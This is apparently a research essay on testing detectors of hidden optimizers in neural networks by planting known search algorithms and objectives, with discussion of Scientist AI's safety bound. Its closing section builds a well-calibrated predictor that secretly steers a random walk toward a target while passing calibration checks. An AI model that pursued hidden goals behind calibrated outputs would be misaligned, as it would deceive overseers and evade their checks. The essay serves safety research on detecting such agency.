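# Testing detectors of hidden agency on networks with planted optimizers

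## What is a planted optimizer, and why test a detector on one?

A planted optimizer is a search process that researchers deliberately build or train into a neural network, so they know it is there. It searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented in the network. Researchers plant optimizers to test detectors, which are procedures for checking whether a network contains an optimizer or pursues a goal. People who work on AI safety want detectors because they worry that ordinary training could produce a network with a goal that nobody chose.

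Suppose a team runs a detector on a newly trained network and the detector finds no optimizer. The network may not contain one, or the detector may have missed it. Nobody can say how strongly the result favors the first explanation until somebody has measured how often the detector misses optimizers that are present.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes how experiments usually test a narrower hypothesis than the one the researcher started with. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network internally proposes candidate answers and then compares them. The experiment might use a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read one quantity from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input). It would then test whether the network stores its candidates in a format that a linear probe can read. If the probe finds nothing, that is evidence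 against the narrow hypothesis but barely affects the broad one. Positive results can also mislead. Researchers who trained probes on AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, could predict "king safety" from its activations, but NicholasKees and janus point out that the probe may have picked up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates strongly with king safety.

Laboratory scientists face the same difficulty with every new assay, and they deal with it by running controls. A positive control is a case known to have the property in question, which a working test must flag. A negative control is a case known to lack it, which a working test must leave alone. For a detector of optimizers, the positive controls are networks with planted optimizers and the negative controls are networks that contain none. Running the detector on both kinds fills in four cells:

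| | Detector flags the network | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network contains an optimizer** | correct alarm | miss |
| **Network contains no optimizer** | false alarm | correct silence |

A detector's sensitivity is the share of networks with planted optimizers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean networks that it leaves unflagged. If it flags 40 of 50 planted networks and 5 of 50 clean ones, its sensitivity is 80 percent and its specificity is 90 percent. Neither figure means much alone, because a detector that flags every network has a sensitivity of 100 percent but a specificity of 0 percent.

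### What counts as an optimizer

All of this assumes that someone can tell which row a network belongs in. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer: a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents.

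Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but optimizes nothing, because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs until one held water. Image classifiers generally don't optimize either, although training optimizes them to make few errors. TreeQN, a network that learns from reward, is an optimizer. Its designers built in a tree search over its internal representation of the environment, so it plans ahead to estimate how good each action is. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network of more ordinary design might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in. They call an optimizer that arises this way a mesa-optimizer; "unplanned optimizer" is a plainer name.

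Two chess programs could play the same move in every position while one searches and the other looks its moves up in an enormous table. On this definition only the program that searches is an optimizer, so behaviour alone can't show whether a program is one. Inferring a goal from behaviour doesn't help either, because some goal always fits. Even a bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. A positive control therefore needs someone who knows what the network computes, and the person who planted the computation is best placed to know.

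Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping to theory rather than trying to make an optimizer. Inducing one in a machine-learning system of 2019 would probably have required an artificial setup designed for that purpose. It would also have been hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, because researchers could interpret little of what networks compute and nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

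An artificial setup is a serious drawback for studying whether ordinary training produces optimizers, but it is nearly the whole point when testing a detector. Even then, optimizers made on purpose may look different from unintended ones. The lack of a precise definition is the more awkward of their two reasons, because it remains a problem even when we build the network ourselves.

The same paper suggests some negative controls. A tabular model, which learns a separate answer for every input, can never be an optimizer. A few rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network trained on it doesn't need to learn search. A detector could pass these easy negatives and still raise false alarms on networks that do complicated, harmless work. An otherwise identical network trained without the planted optimizer is a harder negative, but a less certain one, because training may have produced an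 optimizer anyway.

### Three things one could plant

The definition bundles a search together with an objective, and the two can come apart.

Some search has no lasting objective. A route planner takes a destination and compares paths until it finds a short one. It technically meets the definition of an optimizer, because it scores candidates against an objective while it runs. But that objective comes with the question, and the planner keeps no preference about destinations after answering. According to the forum essay *Searching for Searching for Search*, many algorithms that deserve the name "search" suggest no overarching goal for the model that runs them. They would also look quite different from one another inside a network. One method generates options at random and prunes them, so it holds many candidates at once. Gradient descent holds a single candidate and keeps adjusting it.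 Binary search begins with the whole space and discards half of it at each step. A detector built to spot a list of rival candidates would have a fair chance of finding the generate-and-prune method but could easily miss the other two. The essay settles on a definition that covers all of them and concedes that it is too broad to guide anyone looking for search in a real network.

A system can also serve an objective by following fixed rules. The standard example is a thermostat, which pushes the temperature toward a set point without ever comparing alternatives. *Searching for Searching for Search* borrows agent theorist Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which can try out and evaluate many options, and control, which only ever produces one. A network could contain many thermostat-like rules that all happen to push the same way, for instance by biasing its answers toward one outcome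 whenever a relevant question comes up. Nothing in such a network searches, so it isn't an optimizer, but it could still do whatever damage people feared from one, at least in the situations its rules cover.

The remaining case is search in service of an objective that persists from one input to the next. People who worry about hidden agency usually have this case in mind. Unlike a network that relies on habits, such a network can find new ways to reach its goal in situations that its training never contained.

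In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that their ultimate concern was optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that finding search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but added that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. The route planner shows how a system could search without having a coherent objective, and the thermostat shows how a system could have one without searching. Experimenters should therefore report what they planted along with a detector's score, because catching every planted tree search doesn't show that the detector would work on a network full of tilted habits.

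The boundaries are not sharp. One can describe a thermostat as a search over two options, "up" and "down". A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps before it answers, so it can only approximate an open-ended search with heuristics. Demski treats selection and control as ends of a continuum.

On a popular definition by the alignment researcher Alex Flint, an optimizing system moves predictably from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of targets, despite disturbances. Flint meant this for physical processes in the world, but if we apply it to the computation inside a network, an image classifier seems to qualify. It accepts a vast range of possible images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer until nearly all the probability is on one class. Measuring optimization in bits doesn't exclude the classifier either.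 NicholasKees and janus suggest that picking one solution out of 2^N candidates amounts to N bits of optimization, so a classifier with 1,024 classes performs ten bits of optimization on every image. Yet they report a general sense that this is not the kind of optimization anyone is worried about.

The likely reason is that familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine what they consider next, whereas a classifier can converge on its answer without these steps. This is only an intuition, and NicholasKees and janus admit they are confused. Even so, a classifier is a good negative control for any detector that might mistake convergence for search.

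### A predictor that is supposed to have no goals

The question of hidden optimizers has an unusual edge when the network's only job is to estimate probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a research programme called Scientist AI, which aims to build a system that explains and forecasts without wanting anything. At its centre is an inference network. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it an "inference machine" and define it as a neural network that approximates the Bayesian posterior predictive. In symbols, for a question x, an answer y and data D,

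P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(y | x, T) · P(T | D),

where T ranges over theories that might explain the data. Each theory makes its own prediction, and the network's answer should be the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is given the data. Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight. Nobody can carry out this sum exactly, because there are far too many theories, so a network learns to approximate the result.

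Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a formal proposal. Their Predictor, Q, answers a query with Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that statement y is true given context x. The training data separate facts from reports, so a claim found on a web page enters as "this source claimed X" rather than as X. The training loss is zero only when Q matches the Bayesian posterior on every query. The paper sets out requirements and arguments for such a network and leaves empirical validation to later work.

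The system also uses the Predictor to screen the Predictor's own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This check works only if the Predictor's harm estimates are honest. If it underestimated the harm on particular queries, the system would release harmful answers to them.

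This is why Bengio and colleagues emphasize what they call consequence-invariant training. A Predictor may forecast consequences, but the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network must not favor or penalize it because of what happens when people use its answers. If developers kept whichever version had the lowest error after deployment, for example, they could end up choosing a version because it made the world easier to predict, which would reward steering. In a stricter, mathematical form of the requirement, future events are relabelled in ways that leave the prior unchanged, and training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The paper illustrates this with a predictor whose forecasts push a random walk left or right.

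The symmetry requirement applies to the training process. An individual network can break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, and a freshly initialized one almost certainly does, so a detector might still have something to find.

### The safety bound and the inner optimizer

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. Fix a harmful event. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guard raises the log-odds of that event, relative to a system that never answers, by more than a chosen threshold. The log-odds of an event with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), and the paper computes the probabilities under the honest posterior. Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in one band have nearly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when one draws networks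 at random from the initialization distribution. C_bad is a cap on how many times over training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The total chance is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in a band times the dangerous share within it. Each share is at most C_bad times its initial value, and that initial value is at most R_shell. Since the band probabilities add up to one, the total chance is at most C_bad times R_shell. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous in the worst band and training could multiply that share by at most a hundred, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand.

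So everything depends on the two factors. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved turns with each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all ten thousand would be 10^−20000. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. An optimizer inside the network would break independence, because it is a single mechanism that could produce all ten thousand errors together. The calculation is therefore least informative in the case a detector is meant to catch.

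The paper takes up this objection directly: might an inner optimizer emerge, even under consequence-invariant training, and generalize in goal-directed ways that the loss never rewarded? There are some reasons to take the possibility seriously. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which a learning algorithm has P bits of optimization to spend on an environment with N different kinds of situation. It can tune responses in advance, which spreads its effort over all N, or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that does x bits of optimization of its own each time it runs. Each situation then receives

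(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows the first term shrinks, and building the search into the network looks better and better. They admit to many questionable simplifications. But a Predictor that must answer questions about nearly anything faces a large N, and many of the questions will concern people. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a system able to reason about optimizing humans could reuse the same machinery to optimize.

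Other considerations suggest that an unplanned optimizer is less likely. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and Hubinger and colleagues think that memory makes optimizers more likely. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" in a theory cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and that any scheming by a network short of computation would worsen its predictions elsewhere. The first argument applies to the theories the network averages over, but not obviously to the network's own weights, where an unplanned optimizer would be. The second does apply to the weights, but it is much weaker if the optimizer also helps with prediction.

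In the 2026 reply, Bengio and colleagues argue instead that at zero loss the Predictor equals the posterior, which has no goals of its own. Above zero loss, they say, the source of bad outputs doesn't matter. It could be an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation error, or a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. In each case, sustained harm requires a structured pattern of wrong estimates. Such patterns are rare within any band, and training can make them more common only through accidental correlation, which C_bad measures. Bengio and colleagues grant one remaining concern, that an optimizer in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering safety-critical answers. They expect it either to show up in explanations that people can audit or to be covered by the bound.

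The reply is right that the theorem covers optimizers, since a dangerous Predictor counts as dangerous whatever its internal structure. But it doesn't show that the factors are small when optimizers are possible. If low loss on hard queries requires search, because inference itself sometimes requires optimization, then training will favour networks that search, and a dangerous Predictor might need some of the same machinery. That would be an accidental correlation in the paper's sense, and possibly a large one. To check for such correlations, the paper proposes testing whether, among networks with matched loss, features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, predict membership in a stand-in for the dangerous set.

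Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They suggest trying to refute the claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors from independent starting points, then using red-teaming or adversarial search to look for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but they say that empirical probes cannot certify such claims, so finding none would not establish that R_shell is small.

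Suppose 1,000 Predictors are drawn fairly from one band, and a test that never misses a dangerous one finds none. The true share of dangerous Predictors in the band could still be about 0.3 percent, because a share that high would give 1,000 clean results roughly one time in twenty. That is far larger than the tiny fractions the argument needs. If the test catches only half of the dangerous Predictors, the figure doubles to about 0.6 percent, and if nobody knows what the test catches, the figure can't be calculated.

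Certification will therefore have to rely on structural arguments, which detectors do not replace. But refutation needs instruments that work. Red-teaming finds bad harm estimates only on the queries that somebody thinks to ask, so even extensive red-teaming could miss an optimizer that misbehaves on a few rare queries. A detector that examines the network's internals might find the optimizer without the right query. However, the detector looks for optimizers, while the theorem concerns dangerous Predictors. Some optimizers will be harmless parts of inference, and some dangerous Predictors may run on habits alone, so an alarm is a reason to examine a network closely but does not by itself count against R_shell. How much weight to give the absence of an alarm depends on the detector's sensitivity for this type of network. To measure that sensitivity, researchers can build inference networks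 that already contain an optimizer and count how many the detector finds.

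## How can a known search algorithm be built into a network?

To measure how many planted optimizers a detector finds, researchers must first be sure that the optimizers are there. They can be most certain when they write a network's weights by hand, and least certain when they train a network on a task and hope that it learns to search. Between these extremes, they can force a network to follow a chosen program during training, or build a search loop into its architecture. All of these methods can plant a search, but some of the cleanest examples contain no objective of their own.

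### Writing the weights

Most hand-written examples are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token (word or symbol) in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights. Because the compiled network's algorithm is known in advance, the paper proposes using such networks to test interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out a network's algorithm. It also says that compiled networks are less expressive, efficient and realistic than ordinary ones, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

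Several papers from 2026 describe how to write weights for search. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies search in a tree hidden from the network. At each step the network picks a node to visit, and the environment returns a noisy estimate of that node's value and a list of its children. Kim and colleagues prove that three layers are enough for an exact best-first search, which always visits an unvisited node whose parent has the highest estimated value. With twelve layers, a transformer can instead walk down from the root at every step, as in a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones. The networks get wider as the search gets longer. For two children per node and a budget of 50 steps, their formulas give a width of 110 numbers per token for the best-first search and 726 for the walks from the root.

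The proof uses an idealized transformer with no layer normalization, feed-forward blocks that can compute any function of a single token, and attention that selects the best match instead of averaging over many. A detector written for standard transformers might need changes to run on it.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds depth-first search from two attention heads. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end and backs up if that branch fails. One head retrieves the moves already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other reads the node's label and favors going up at a wrong leaf and going down everywhere else.

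An example with invented weights shows how the heads work together. Each node has two children, and at a fresh node each downward move scores 5 while "up" scores −10, so the network moves down to one of the children. If that child fails, the first head subtracts 60 from the move that led there. The scores are then −55, 5 and −10, so the network tries the other child. If that fails too, the head splits its attention between the two tried moves and subtracts 30 from each. Both then score −25, so the network moves up, because "up" has the highest score at −10.

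In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search on graphs whose edges are all listed in the input. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the token for an edge's endpoint also contains the edge's starting point. In the second layer, a forward head gives unvisited neighbors a high score and cancels the visited ones, while a backtracking head gives the node's parent a lower score. The search therefore returns to the parent only when no unvisited neighbor remains.

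Extra layers add look-ahead. With k layers, for k of three or more, the network can test before each move whether a neighbor leads to the goal within

1 + 2^(k−3)

moves, which is 2 moves for three layers and 33 for eight. This is the part closest to the worry about inference networks. The other constructions make one move per pass and keep the history of the search in their input, whereas a network that answers a query in a single pass would have to do all its searching between its first layer and its last.

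These examples don't plant a whole optimizer. In the tree searches, the weights contain the search rule, but the environment determines which outcomes are good, because it supplies the node values or signals when the network has reached the goal.

### A best-first search, layer by layer

The three-layer search is small enough to trace by hand. Suppose the network has visited three nodes. The first, A, had value 0.3 and children B and C. B and C tied, and the network happened to pick B. B had value 0.2 and children D and E. The network then visited C, because C's parent had a higher value (0.3) than the parent of D and E (0.2). C had value 0.7 and children F and G. The whole record is now in the input, and the network must choose a fourth node.

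| Node | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Chance of selection in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | visited | not a candidate | 0 |
| B | listed as a child, also visited | not a candidate | 0 |
| C | listed as a child, also visited | not a candidate | 0 |
| D | listed as a child | candidate, 0.2 from B | 0 |
| E | listed as a child | candidate, 0.2 from B | 0 |
| F | listed as a child | candidate, 0.7 from C | 1/2 |
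| G | listed as a child | candidate, 0.7 from C | 1/2 |

Layer 1 marks each mention of a node as either a visit or an entry in a list of children. Layer 2 uses the marks to find the candidates, which are nodes that appear only as children, and fetches the value of each one's parent. Layer 3 picks the candidate with the highest parent value. If the network now visits F and finds a value of 0.1 and children H and I, the candidates become D and E at 0.2, G at 0.7, and H and I at 0.1, so it goes to G next.

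The network keeps no internal state between steps, so every pass rebuilds the list of candidates from the record. The list has a known location, which is useful for testing a detector. A probe for "value of this candidate's parent" should succeed after layer 2, and if it fails there, the problem is in the probe.

### Pinning the computation during training

Compiled networks differ from ordinary ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping directions, which ordinary networks are thought to do. A detector could learn to recognize compiled networks by their zeros.

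Gupta and colleagues therefore keep the compiled program but train a new transformer to follow it. They treat the compiled network as a causal model, a description of which internal quantities determine which others. They then map each of its parts to a part of a larger transformer, usually leaving some attention heads unassigned. Their method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, combines three penalties:

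1. Run the transformer normally and penalize wrong answers.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run both models on the base, but replace the activation of one mapped part with the value it would have on the source. Penalize the transformer if its output differs from the compiled model's.
3. Make the same kind of replacement in a part of the transformer that maps to nothing in the program. Penalize any departure from the correct answer for the base input.

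The total loss is L = L_behavior + L_interchange + w · L_strict, with w between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task.

An older method lacks the third penalty, and Gupta and colleagues show why that matters with a program that computes 3x + 2. A network with three nodes, only one of them mapped, can give perfect answers and respond correctly to every replacement at the mapped node while the other two nodes still affect the output. The experimenter's answer key would then wrongly omit those two nodes, and a tool that correctly identified either one would be marked wrong.

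Training continued until the transformer passed every replacement test on held-out inputs, for both mapped and unmapped parts. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often a replacement at each node changed the answer. Several nodes outside the intended circuit had sizable effects in networks trained without the strict penalty, but these effects were small in networks trained with it.

The one problem they found was that nodes outside the circuit affected the output when they set activations to zero, instead of replacing them with an average or with values from another input. They say that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but also that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The result is less alarming than it first looks because the strict penalty allows an outside node to make a constant contribution, which zeroing would remove.

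The finished benchmark contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to score five circuit discovery methods, which try to find the connections that carry out a task. One method, ACDC, intervenes on connections and measures the effect on the output. It clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which nodes it can mask (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits identified by hand, found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

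The way the circuit was planted may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues note that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and suggest that this could explain the weak results of two gradient-based methods. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on these tiny networks will not be faithful on a leading language model. I would not draw that conclusion about the gradient-based methods, since they may have failed because of how these networks were trained.

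Each of these networks performs one small algorithmic task, and the benchmark tests circuit discovery, not the detection of optimizers. But the method does not depend on the choice of program. One could use the best-first search above as the causal model, and the quantities to replace would be whether a node is a candidate and the value of its parent.

### Building the search into the architecture

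Another option is to give the network a search loop and let training fill in the details. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) does this with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. It starts with a guess at how good each state is and repeatedly improves it:

V_new(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_old(s′) ].

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the chance of landing in state s′, the sum runs over possible next states, and γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. On a grid, a convolution (a weighted sum over nearby cells) can compute the bracket for every cell and action at once, and the largest result across actions becomes each cell's new value. The network repeats these two operations K times. If only the last cell of a corridor carries a reward and each convolution reaches one cell in every direction, the effect of the reward spreads one cell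 per round. After K rounds, the reward cannot guide the network from much more than K cells away.

The designers fix the value iteration loop, but the network learns the rewards and transitions from data such as an expert's routes. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) reports that these networks plan paths much more successfully than ordinary convolutional and feedforward ones. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that they can also plan on new grids without further training if the new grids look similar and moves work in much the same way. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) describes a network of the same family, modeled on Monte Carlo tree search instead of value iteration.

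Such a network contains the loop but might not use it to search. *Value Iteration Networks* claims only that the module is capable of approximate value iteration. Earlier layers might learn to produce a reward map that already marks the route, so the loop adds little. We therefore need to check that this planted optimizer searches, which is unnecessary for the hand-written ones.

The objective is easy to locate because the reward map is a separate array of numbers, which experimenters can read or edit. But a block of identical weights repeated K times is also easy to recognize. A detector could score well on these networks by spotting the block, and then miss a search that ordinary training had spread across different layers.

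### Training on a task that needs search

The least controlled method is to train an ordinary network on a task that seems to require search. Some game-playing networks have learned to plan this way, but graph problems are easier to analyze. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections, a start node and a goal node, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal in a single pass.

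The training data strongly affected what the network learned. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly when it had to search five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set, in which short and long searches were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million balanced examples became nearly perfect. A version trained only on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

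To find the algorithm, the researchers disturbed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important connection used. They concluded that the network computes a set of reachable nodes for every node at the same time. For example, in the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, each node's set might first cover one step, so node 1 has {1, 2} and node 2 has {2, 3}. A layer can merge these into {1, 2, 3} for node 1. If node 3's set has meanwhile grown to {3, 4, 5}, the next merge gives node 1 the whole chain. The number of steps covered can double at every layer, although the trained networks often made smaller merges than they could have.

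This path-merging algorithm explained almost all the examples Saparov and colleagues examined from their well-trained models. As a control, they ran the same analysis on an untrained network and did not find the algorithm. Like binary search, path-merging has no list of alternative plans for a detector to find.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task shrank toward zero as the graphs grew. More parameters didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size showed no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Letting a network write out a depth-first search one step at a time made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult. The researchers leave open whether much larger models, or a training curriculum,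 would do better.

Curricula do help in simpler settings. Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only reaching the goal can produce their two-head mechanism if training moves from one-level trees to two-level trees. Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar result for gradient training on examples of depth-first search, but with the first layer fixed in advance. Getting a network to learn a known type of search may require controlling its training this closely.

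A network may solve a task without using the algorithm the experimenter had in mind. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to zero after 58. Earlier work had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, as one adds hours on a clock face. A standard transformer did this, but one trained with constant attention averaged the two points, giving a point inside the circle, and computed the sum from the "pizza slice" that contained it.

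Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so a probe that looked for circles would have found them in both. Two other measurements distinguished the algorithms. The Pizza network's output responded almost identically to small changes in either number (a similarity of 99 percent, against 33 percent for the Clock network), and its confidence depended on how far apart the two numbers were. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Modular addition isn't search, but if a network can learn an unexpected algorithm for a task this simple, training a network on a planning task is not enough to label it an optimizer.

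### Checking that the plant took

The easiest check is to test the network on new problems, preferably ones that need more search than the training problems did. For example, after training on one-level trees, Yang and colleagues' network solved them almost perfectly, but its success rate on trees with l levels and k branches per node was at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). It had learned to leave a wrong leaf and avoid repeating moves, but not to back out of an inner node whose children had all failed. After training on two-level trees, it could also handle deeper ones.

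A network can perform well on new problems without using the algorithm it was trained to imitate. Kim and colleagues also trained standard transformers to imitate their search algorithms, and the imitations matched the originals on six measures of performance. They then compared the probabilities that each imitation and its original gave to the next node. Imitations of best-first search were close to the originals, but imitations of the searches that walk down from the root were much further off. Kim and colleagues note that the training records left out the walk and that the order of some visits hardly affects the result. So these networks may search well, but they are poor positive controls for a detector of Monte Carlo tree search.

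A more direct check is to disable the part that is supposed to search. In the worked example, if we replace the values that layer 2 fetches with a constant, D, E, F and G tie and the network picks one of them at random. It still makes legal moves and may still find the goal, but it no longer favors promising branches. Losing only this ability is better evidence that the disabled part searches than complete failure would be, because damaging almost any important part of a network can make it fail. The experimenters should also damage other parts and confirm that doing so doesn't have the same effect.

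The last check changes only the objective. If we exchange the values fetched from B and C, then D and E carry 0.7 and F and G carry 0.2, so the network should choose D or E. In a value iteration network, we could move the peak of the learned reward map without changing the picture of the grid, and the route should shift toward the new peak. Gupta and colleagues used the same replacement step in their training method, but they applied it to the steps of small algorithms rather than to goals.

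Yang and colleagues' depth-first search has no internal goal that can be swapped for another, so it can serve as a positive control for search detectors but not for goal detectors.

### Certainty against realism

It is clearest what the hand-written networks compute, but they least resemble the products of ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues' networks are a compromise. They are still tiny, but their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and ACDC behaves more similarly on these two kinds of network than on compiled and normally trained ones. Networks that learned to search by themselves are more natural, and language models trained to hold a hidden objective are closer still to the systems people worry about. But experimenters know what they trained those language models to pursue, not how the models compute their answers.

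Learned plants also have a circularity problem. Saparov and colleagues used an interpretability method to discover that their networks merge paths. If a detector relies on similar methods, testing it on these networks partly measures whether the two methods give the same result, and the score would not reveal an error that both share.

One way around this is to put the same behavior into networks by several methods and see whether the detector's result changes. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, does something like this with small recurrent networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games by following fixed rules, without searching. Crayton compiled some of them directly from the rules, disguised others by permuting, rescaling and padding their hidden units, and trained a third group to copy the same behavior. Training never reproduced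 the two largest sets of rules exactly, so the trained group contains only the easier cases. Tests of planted optimizers will have the same bias if they discard the networks where planting failed.

Crayton then tested how much simple weight statistics reveal. In the compiled networks, counting the hidden units that both receive and send signals revealed how many internal states the policy had. Disguising the networks changed the counts but not their order. But a set of 22 summary statistics could not distinguish two different strategies with the same number of states, or distinguish either from a control network that Crayton had made meaningless by shuffling its weights. A language model that read the weights recovered the full policy in 62 of 66 attempts, so the information was still there.

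Shuffled copies would make good negative controls for planted optimizers too. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys the computation. If a detector flags both the original and its shuffled copy, it is probably reacting to the size or spread of the weights, so flagging the original should not count as finding a search.

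## How can an objective be planted in a probabilistic predictor?

A predictor outputs only probabilities, so an objective inside it can affect the world only if something responds to them. Something often does, as when economic forecasts move market prices or election forecasts change turnout, which are both examples from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Researchers call such forecasts performative.

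When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast can be honest. Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast q to match the Predictor's estimate after it accounts for the effect of releasing q. A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point, and a question can have several fixed points or none. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, announcing a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run makes that the actual probability. Announcing 90 percent is as honest by this standard as announcing 10 percent, but it makes a run far more likely. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy can't determine which one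 to announce.

In the Scientist AI design, the code around the network is supposed to choose between fixed points, using explicit criteria that people can audit. We can plant an objective by letting the network make this choice instead.

### A predictor that steers a random walk

Bengio and colleagues describe a simple world with a whole range of fixed points. A position z moves one step right or left at each tick. The predictor announces a probability q that the next step will be to the right, and if q lies between 1/4 and 3/4, z does move right with probability q. Anything outside this range has the same effect as the nearer end of it. (The inequality printed in the paper would make the probability 1 − q, but the paper's argument requires forecasts in this range to come true.)

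They use the walk to show what a symmetric predictor cannot do. The predictor below, along with its numbers, is an extension of their example and doesn't appear in the paper. Pick a target position g and let the predictor announce

q(z) = 3/4 if z < g, 1/2 if z = g, 1/4 if z > g.

All three of the predictor's forecasts are well calibrated. For example, when it gives z a 3/4 probability of moving right, z moves right three times out of four. Yet z moves toward g at an average of half a step per tick, and then stays close to it.

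To see how close, let π(d) be the long-run share of time that z spends d steps to the right of g. In the long run, z must cross between two neighboring positions equally often in both directions. For g and the position to its right, this means π(0) · 1/2 = π(1) · 3/4, so π(1) is two-thirds of π(0). Further out, π(d) · 1/4 = π(d+1) · 3/4, so each share is a third of the previous one. The positions to the right of g therefore add up to

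π(0) · 2/3 · (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = π(0).

The shares for the positions to the left add up to the same amount. Since all the shares sum to one, z spends 1/3 of its time at g and 2/9 at each neighboring position, so it is within one step of g for 7/9 of the time. A predictor that always gave a probability of 1/2 would be equally well calibrated, but z would then move with no bias toward g and would typically be about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 ticks.

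A calibration check groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the event happened. Over 9,000 ticks after z has settled near g, the steering predictor makes each of its three forecasts about 3,000 times. z then moves to the right about 2,250 times when the forecast is 3/4, about 1,500 times when it is 1/2 and about 750 times when it is 1/4, so the predictor passes. It also passes when each position is checked separately, because its forecasts are correct at every position.

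The steering predictor looks more accurate than the neutral one. A correct forecast of q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which averages about 0.21 for the steering predictor and is always 0.25 for the neutral predictor, which announces 1/2.

We can write this predictor as a network with two hidden units:

q(z) = 1/4 + [ReLU(g − z + 1) − ReLU(g − z − 1)] / 4,

where ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The target is part of the constant in each unit, so experimenters know where it is and can move it.

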